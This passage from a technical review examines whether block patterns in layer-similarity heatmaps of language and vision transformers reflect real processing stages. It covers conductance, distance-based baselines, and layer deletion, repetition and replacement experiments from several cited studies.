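In the instruction-tuned Llama model, cosine similarity selected layers 24–27 for removal. CKA selected layers 24–26 and layer 31, which is at or next to the end of the network. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 70.4% for the intact model, 43.0% after the cosine-based removal and 5.8% after the CKA-based one. A likely reason is that CKA ignores rotations. A late layer that rotates the representation towards the directions the output step uses would look almost inactive under CKA, but the output step can't compensate for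 its removal. Cosine similarity would detect the rotation, but it doesn't always lead to the better choice of layers. On a test of general knowledge, the Qwen model scored 70.0% after the CKA-based removal and 56.1% after the cosine-based one.

A block that appears under only one measure may still be real, but its description should be limited to what that measure detects. An Edge-Edit island, for example, is a run of layers with stable nearest neighbours. A block that appears in CKA but not in cosine similarity could come from layers that rotate the representations while preserving their arrangement, or from a few tokens with very long vectors.

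### How a smooth band can pass for blocks

Sakajo and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the layers into two, three or four groups. The algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the map contains none. They judged the groups by whether different prompts gave the same ones and by how sharp the borders were.

Agreement between prompts is weak evidence of blocks. If every prompt produces nearly the same smooth band, the algorithm will divide the layers in the same places each time. Cosine similarity on Llama 3.1 8B gave essentially perfect agreement between prompts for two, three and four groups.

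To measure the sharpness of borders, they used conductance. For a group of layers G, this is

$$\varphi(G)=\frac{a(G,\bar G)}{\min\left(a(G,V),\,a(\bar G,V)\right)},$$

where V contains all the layers, $\bar G$ contains those outside the group, and a(A, B) is the sum of the similarities between the layers in A and those in B. Lower values mean sharper borders. The measure needs a reference point, because a completely uniform map cut into k equal groups has a conductance of 1 − 1/k. That is 0.50 for two groups, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. The cosine maps of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48, 0.63 and 0.73, barely better than no structure at all.

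Edge-Edit did better, with 0.57 for three groups, but a band can do as well. Take the input embeddings and 32 layers, and let similarity fall by 4% with each layer of distance. Cutting this band into three equal groups also gives an average of 0.57. The comparison is more informative for the three groups that Edge-Edit found on one prompt:

| Group in Llama 3.1 8B | Edge-Edit | Uniform map | Band fading by 4% per layer |
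|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings to layer 3 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Layers 4–17 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Layers 18–32 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The first group is far more separate than either reference predicts, so the edge after layer 3 is probably not arbitrary. The last group looks just like a piece of the band. These comparisons assume that the Edge-Edit scores run from 0 to 1 like other similarities.

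However, logit-lens results separately support the edge at layer 18, where Llama began to select among the answer letters A to D. In Qwen, the same change came at layer 22, one layer after its edge. Both examples come from multiple-choice questions, where such a switch is easy to see.

Thresholds can also create groups. Suppose the similarity between layers d steps apart is 0.97 to the power d, and a block is any run of layers whose pairs all score at least 0.90. Layers three steps apart score 0.91 and layers four steps apart score 0.89, so any four consecutive layers qualify. Grouping forward from layer 1 would divide a 32-layer network into eight blocks, and starting from layer 3 would move all the edges. With a threshold of 0.80, the same network would have four blocks.

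*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* uses a rule that always finds a run of layers. The rule selects the longest run where the smoothed change is at least 70% of its highest value, and it enforces a minimum width. In the 8B Llama model, it selected 15 of the 32 layers. The researchers wanted to replace fewer weights, so they raised the threshold to 85% for that model and got eight layers. The selected run also depends on the input. When they repeated the selection with problems from a harder competition, the new run overlapped the original in two of six model pairs for one year's problems and in none for the next year's.

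Colour scales also affect what a reader sees. A scale that starts at 0.85 can make small differences look like sharp edges, while one from 0 to 1 can hide them. Scales with only a few colours turn a gradual decline into steps, and on a coarse grid the stepped outline of a band looks like a row of squares. The brain-organisation paper clips its maps of changes in CKA at ±0.06, which makes small changes visible but gives a change of 0.06 the same colour as one of 0.30. Printing a few values, such as the averages inside a square, in its far corner and just across its edge, avoids the problem.

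### A baseline that depends only on distance

To test for blocks, a researcher can compare the heatmap with the smooth band that fits it best. For a map M with L layers, this means averaging all the cells that are the same distance from the diagonal:

$$m(d)=\frac{1}{L-d}\sum_{i=1}^{L-d}M_{i,i+d}.$$

The baseline map has the value m(d) wherever two layers are d steps apart. If similarity depends only on distance, subtracting this map from the original heatmap gives zero everywhere. If there is a block, the difference is positive in the block's corners farthest from the diagonal and negative close to the diagonal at the block's edge.

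For example, take eight layers in two true blocks of four, with similarities of 0.90 inside the blocks and 0.30 between them. Of the seven pairs of neighbouring layers, six lie inside a block and one crosses the edge, so their mean similarity, m(1), is 0.81. Of the five pairs three steps apart, two lie inside a block, so m(3) is 0.54. Subtracting these means leaves +0.36 at the far corner of each block and −0.51 in the cell between layers 4 and 5.

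In transformers, subtracting this baseline would leave the later layers looking like a weak block even if the layers' updates were uncorrelated and equal in size. Such updates give a CKA of 0.50 between layers 5 and 10 but 0.83 between layers 25 and 30.

Multiplying the similarities of neighbouring layers solves this:

$$P_{ij}=\prod_{k=i}^{j-1}M_{k,k+1}.$$

For updates of equal size, neighbouring layers k and k + 1 have a CKA of k / (k + 1), and the product of these values from layer 5 to layer 10 is 5/10. The product also reproduces an even band, and the cosine map of any network whose updates are orthogonal to what came before. It allows layers to change the representation at different rates, so comparing a heatmap with it tests only whether distant layers are more alike than the steps between them suggest. In the eight-layer example, the product predicts 0.73 for the far corner of a block,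 but the actual value is 0.90. In LLaDA-8B, neighbouring cosines of 0.93 would give about 0.70 for layers five steps apart and 0.48 for layers ten steps apart.

These baselines work best with debiased scores, because plain CKA inflates the low scores of distant layers most. In a band whose true CKA falls by 10% per layer, inflation that raises a score of 0 to 0.80 would give neighbours a score of 0.98 and layers ten steps apart 0.87. Multiplying the ten neighbour scores between those distant layers predicts 0.82, so the band would appear to contain a slight block.

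A block that passes either test is not just a smooth band, but a dominant component could still produce it. If ten layers share only one component, which holds 20% of the variance, every pair scores about 0.86, while the product predicts 0.26 for the first and last layers. The block stands out clearly, and only removing the component or the tokens behind it would reveal its source. None of the transformer studies above seems to report a comparison with either baseline.

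### Untrained networks and other seeds

A network with random weights has learned no stages, so any block in its heatmap must come from the architecture, the inputs or the measure. Gahtan and colleagues' results suggest that this control matters, since untrained copies of OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had maps that were, on average, about as bright as the trained models' or brighter. These averages don't show where any blocks were. A useful comparison would use the same texts, measure and colour scale for the trained and untrained maps, and check whether their block edges coincide.

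Sakajo and colleagues found that OLMo2 7B already had fairly large Edge-Edit islands in its higher layers after 1,000 training steps. As training continued to more than 900,000 steps, these islands shrank and neighbouring layers became more alike, so large islands are not a sign of a well-trained model.

Comparisons between seeds are also scarce. Phang and his co-authors compared two fine-tuning runs, but both began from the same pretrained model. In ResNets, blocks always appeared, but their size and position varied between seeds. If the edges of a language model's blocks also moved when only the seed changed, it would be hard to argue that each edge marks a fixed step in processing language. Edges that stayed in place would be stronger evidence for fixed steps, but the researcher would still have to exclude first tokens, because separately trained models all tend to develop massive activations.

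## Do the layers inside a block do interchangeable work?

In the language models tested so far, layers inside a block mostly don't do interchangeable work. A model can often lose a layer from the middle of a block with little harm, but it fails quickly when copies of one layer replace that layer's neighbours. Vision transformers come closer to supporting the idea of stages, because two or three repeated layers can reproduce most of a trained network's performance, though only after researchers train those layers for the purpose. There is no strong evidence in either case that a block's edges are the right places to divide a network.

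### Similar states, different operations

Two layers can have nearly the same representation even if the change between them decides the model's answer. Suppose a language model must choose between answers A and B. It scales its residual stream to length 1, then multiplies one coordinate by 50 to get A's lead over B in logits. If a layer changes only this coordinate, from −0.03 to +0.03, the probability of A rises from 18% to 82%. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is 0.998, so the heatmap shows almost no change.

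The cosine similarity can also drop to about 0.5 without the output changing at all. This happens if half of the stream's squared length lies in directions that no later weights read, and a layer replaces that half with unrelated content of the same length.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this separation in deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by a series of matrices. With two matrices, the hidden representation is $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. Changing $W_2$ alone changes the function and leaves the hidden representation unchanged. Replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, changes the representation but not the function.

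"Interchangeable" can also mean either that a later layer can work with an earlier layer's output in place of its usual input, or that one layer's weights can do another layer's job. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) and *Model Stitching* (2023) test the first meaning by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The second meaning matters more for stages, but a successful connection doesn't show that layers are interchangeable in that sense.

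*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity under a stricter definition. It treats two representations as similar when they are equally useful for reconstructing the input, which makes them equally useful for any task computed from the input. CKA doesn't meet that standard because it gives small components so little weight. The guarantee also concerns only what someone could read from the two representations, so two consecutive layers that discard nothing could satisfy it while performing quite different operations.

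### What deletion, swapping and repetition test

If layers make only small updates to the residual stream, each one writes nearly the same update even when earlier layers change slightly. Deleting a layer then removes its update and changes little else. Swapping two neighbours has almost no effect, because nearly the same two updates are added in a different order. Replacing several layers with copies of one adds that layer's update several times and loses the updates from the others.

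Suppose that ten layers each write an update of length 1, and that any two of these updates have a cosine of ρ. Deleting all ten moves the final stream by

$$\sqrt{10\,(1+9\rho)},$$

and replacing all ten with copies of one of them moves it by

$$\sqrt{90\,(1-\rho)}.$$

| Cosine between updates | Error after deleting ten layers | Error after ten copies of one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
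| 0.25 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |

Layers that write identical updates are perfectly interchangeable, but deleting all of them does the most damage because their updates add up in one direction. Layers with unrelated updates can't replace one another, yet deleting them all does less damage. Tolerance to deletion is therefore poor evidence that layers share a stage. Comparing deletion with repetition, where one layer is repeated in place of the others, is more informative because repetition does less damage than deletion only when the average cosine between the layers' updates is above about 0.44.

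The calculation treats each layer's update as fixed. Real layers respond to their input, so later layers may partly compensate for a missing one.

### Language models tolerate deletion but not repetition

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran these tests on Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They didn't retrain Llama2-7B. Its cosine heatmap shows one large group of middle layers, with about two layers outside it at each end. In Llama2-13B, they saw four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1–3, the middle layers, and the last one or two layers.

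Deleting more of the middle layers lowered performance gradually. The decline was similar in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters when they lost the same percentage of layers. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than deleting them. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer did the most damage, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing.

By the calculation above, this ordering suggests that the middle layers' updates have an average cosine below about one half. Sun and colleagues concluded that these layers share a representation space but perform different functions. They also redrew the heatmap after changing about five middle layers. After deletion, it followed the same trend as the original, but after repetition, the states drifted steadily apart.

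They next ran the middle layers side by side on the same input and averaged the results. To a first approximation, averaging M layers leaves only 1/M of their total update, so the model should need about M passes through them to make up the difference. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, which suggests that the middle layers' contributions add up and that their order matters only somewhat.

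Layer order mattered more for mathematics and reasoning than for tests of common sense. Llama2-7B, with some middle layers running in parallel, set up the right multiplications in one word problem but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. So layers whose order hardly affects one task can depend on one another in a different task.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then compared predictions on a million tokens with those of the unmodified models. Except when the changes were at the ends of the network, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. In the middle, swapping did less harm than deleting, as the small-update account predicts.

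### Does behaviour change at the edges?

Behaviour clearly changes near the first and last layers. In both studies, removing the first layer or layers was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Sun and colleagues note that the performance curve for skipping layers in Llama2-7B closely matches its cosine heatmap.

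However, a single layer can be indispensable without being a stage. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Without that layer, the rest of the network receives input unlike anything in its training. Deleting layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B would presumably do similar damage, whatever the neighbouring layers do, because it creates the massive activations that the model depends on.

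The middle of the network is harder to interpret. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, with a boundary about halfway through where the layers switch from building up features of the text to turning those features into predictions. The evidence for this boundary comes from the logit lens, the relative size of attention and feed-forward outputs, and the types of neurons at each depth. Deletion doesn't reveal it, because the model tolerates the loss of a layer on either side. If the boundary is real, layers can do different work even where the deletion curve is flat.

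A simple reason for the flat curve is that the updates are small. Removing an update that is 20% as long as the stream, and at right angles to it, turns the stream by only 11 degrees, so the next layer receives nearly its usual input. Lad and colleagues also suggest that residual connections give the network many short paths, so no single layer is essential. Neither explanation requires the deletable layers to do the same job. The mild effect of deleting layers from ResNet blocks is ambiguous for the same reason.

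Dividing the damage from removing a layer by the size of that layer's update would help separate how much the update matters from how large it is. A layer with a small update but a large effect would then stand out, even inside a uniformly bright square of the heatmap.

### Replacing a block with one repeated layer

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) directly test whether blocks in vision transformers reflect reusable computation. They hypothesize that a trained network's many layers can be rewritten as a few layers, each applied several times in a row.

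An algorithm used a cosine heatmap to divide the layers into a chosen number of consecutive segments, favouring high average similarity within each one. For DINOv2 ViT-B, a 12-layer image model, the best division into two segments was layers 1–7 and 8–12, and the best division into three was layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

For each segment, they trained one new transformer layer to replace all the layers in it. The new layer runs as many times as the segment has layers, and after each run its output has to match the output of the next layer in the original network. They first trained the segments separately, with the original activations available as inputs, and later joined them so that each step had to handle the errors of earlier steps. Matching all the intermediate states prevents the new layer from doing all the computation in one run and nothing in the others.

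They then froze the networks and trained simple readouts for three tasks:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth estimation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated layers | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three repeated layers | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four repeated layers | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
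| Smaller DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

A copy with two repeated layers kept 96% of the original's classification accuracy but only 83% of its segmentation score. At every number of repeated layers tested, the copy did worse than the small DINOv2 model on segmentation and depth. Labelling a whole picture seems to require less of the original computation than describing each part of it. The copies' activations mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the originals, but 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the match can be loose.

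The repeated layer also varies between steps. It receives the number of the layer it is imitating and uses this to rescale its attention output, its feed-forward output and its final result, dimension by dimension. Adding this signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% in a partly trained version with three repeated layers.

This experiment shows that one trainable operation can approximate several layers in a row, but not that the original layers already perform that operation. The strongest reason for caution is that, in another of their tests, repeated layers reproduced the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Layers can therefore be easy to replace because of the architecture rather than because the model learned stages.

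Training affects the result. Randomly skipping layers during training (stochastic depth) made the layers more alike and easier to imitate. When the researchers let a network overfit its training images, the imitation got worse. They therefore attribute the block structure partly to the residual architecture and partly to learning.

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies the extreme case, a vision transformer that applies the same layer at every step. Because the weights are the same at every depth, any edge in its heatmap would have to come from changes in the layer's input. Such a network would therefore be a useful control for testing whether edges mark a switch between different learned operations.

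### Do block edges beat arbitrary cuts?

If blocks are stages, dividing a network at the block edges should work better than dividing it elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues compared their chosen segments with random ones, using a vision transformer that reached 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. For each number of segments, they tried ten random divisions into consecutive layers and ten whose segments mixed layers from different depths.

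The divisions based on the heatmap often beat the random average by more than one standard deviation. That advantage is modest, because about one random division in six would do as well if the random results were normally distributed. The random divisions also varied in segment length. A 12-layer network has only 11 places for a single cut, and several of them leave one repeated layer to approximate ten or eleven others. Moving each heatmap-based cut by one or two layers would be a stricter test of whether its exact position matters.

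In another test, they replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 with other layers from the same network, apparently without retraining. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same segment and collapsed when it came from a different one. This is the best direct evidence that layers inside a block can do one another's work. Repetition failed in Llama2, but that experiment replaced more layers as it went on, so the two results are hard to compare.

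Distance could also explain part of the DINOv2 result. When the network is split into two segments, layers 1–7 and 8–12, layers are on average 2.5 steps apart within a segment and 6 steps apart across segments. Nearby layers would replace each other better even if similarity fell gradually with distance and there were no blocks. A comparison that held distance fixed would separate the two explanations, for example by replacing layer 7 with layer 6 and then with layer 8.

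The closest test in language models is in *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026). Usama and Jung group layers by similarity, keep one layer from each group, and briefly retrain the smaller model with LoRA, which adjusts relatively few parameters. In one experiment, they cut Qwen2.5-7B from 28 layers to 14 and varied the grouping. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text.

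| How they chose the 14 layers | Perplexity before retraining | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CKA groups that may join distant layers | 1,481 | 48.9 |
| Consecutive segments chosen from the CKA map | 2,710 | 82.9 |
| Consecutive segments of equal length | 56,191 | 99.6 |
| No groups: delete the layers that change their input least | 176,657 | 42.5 |

The full model has a perplexity of 6.67. After retraining, perplexity was 17% lower with consecutive segments based on the CKA map than with segments of equal length. So similarity helped somewhat in choosing where to cut, but a method that ignored blocks did better than both.

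The experiment used one model and one random seed, and its groups are much smaller than the bright squares people usually call blocks. Splitting 28 layers into fourteen equal groups produces pairs. The experiment kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group, which gives no reason to prefer either layer in a pair. Part of the disadvantage of equal segments may therefore come from this arbitrary choice rather than from where the cuts fall.

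The method also runs each remaining layer only once, so it tests whether the model can recover from losing layers, not whether a remaining layer can do the work of the removed ones.

### Similar groups with unequal members

The layers in a group weren't interchangeable in LLaMA-3.1-8B, because the choice of which one to keep greatly affected perplexity. With the same groups, keeping the most typical layer gave a perplexity of 450 after retraining, while keeping the layer that changed its input most gave 35. Usama and Jung describe the groups as having "leaders and followers". On their account, the followers do almost nothing, so they are similar without sharing a job.

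Their groups can also contain layers with plainly different roles. In Qwen2.5-7B, one group joins layers 0–2 with layers 25–27. The logit lens predicts the next token correctly 2% of the time at one layer of this group and 78% at another. Skipping a layer from the group raises perplexity by 312 on average. The costs elsewhere match the group edges only in part:

| Layers of Qwen2.5-7B | Average rise in perplexity from skipping one layer |
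|---|---|
| 3–6 | 14.2 |
| 7–12 | 4.1 |
| 13–17 | 3.8 |
| 18–21 | 42.8 |
| 22–24 | 118.5 |

Skipping a layer lowers performance by almost the same amount on both sides of the block edge between layers 12 and 13. The drop is much larger from layer 18 on, but group averages can't show whether it jumps at the edge there or grows gradually.

The study's main structural claim is that similar layers are often far apart. Across 13 models, it found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 as adjacent pairs. But a 36-layer model has 17 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones in total. The highest ratio, in SmolLM3-3B, means that 93% of non-adjacent pairs passed the threshold, so nearly the whole heatmap is bright. The lowest, in Qwen3-4B, is about what you would get if similarity declined smoothly with distance and fell below 0.8 after four or five layers.

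Usama and Jung used 512 texts and the plain CKA formula. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, unrelated layers would score about 0.87 in the worst case and pass the threshold.

The groups also depend on the measure. Usama and Jung use cosine similarity by default, but switch to CKA if one group contains more than 40% of the layers or if group sizes are otherwise too uneven. They switched for four models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B), in which the largest cosine group held 46–58% of the layers, compared with 22–29% under CKA. Keeping cosine for these models would have raised perplexity by 25.3 on average, while using CKA for the other nine would have raised it by 9.3.

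The switch happens before anyone measures the compressed model's performance, so it doesn't select the better result afterwards. But it does mean a large cosine block was a poor guide to which layers to keep in these four models. Usama and Jung think cosine gives too much weight to a few token positions. Mistral-7B fits this explanation badly. Its variance is far more concentrated in a few positions than that of the two models they compared it with, yet its cosine groups were acceptable.

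Some of the published group sizes can't be right. For SmolLM3-3B, 58% of 36 layers is about 21, which leaves only 15 layers for the other 17 groups. The four switches are therefore better evidence that the measures disagree than of how much they disagree.

### Edges and fine-tuning

Even if the layers inside a block aren't interchangeable, the layers at its edges might matter in some other way. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked into this in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They averaged the CKA between each layer and its neighbours, and treated layers with low averages as change-points. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the main change came between layers 8 and 14, with little change after layer 15. They used only the last token of each text, so massive activations at the first token had no direct effect on the CKA.

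They then fine-tuned each model and reset small groups of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning. If the loss rose sharply, fine-tuning had made important changes in those layers. Across five models and five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's average CKA and the loss after the reset ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. The loss rose most when the reset layers were around the change-points.

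This experiment replaces a layer with its own earlier version, never with another layer from the same block. It therefore shows where fine-tuning makes changes that matter, but doesn't test whether neighbouring layers can do one another's work. The link was also weak when fine-tuning started from the base LLaMA-2-7B model, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.15. All the models in the main comparison had already been instruction-tuned, so the pattern may depend on that earlier training.

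A shared trend with depth could explain some of the correlation. If similarity between neighbours rises towards the end of a network while the effect of fine-tuning falls, the two will correlate strongly even if no edge has a special role. Removing the smooth trend from both curves would show whether the dips in CKA still predict where substitution hurts. Liu and colleagues do have separate evidence that the change-points are useful, because fine-tuning only those layers reduced the loss more than fine-tuning other layers did.
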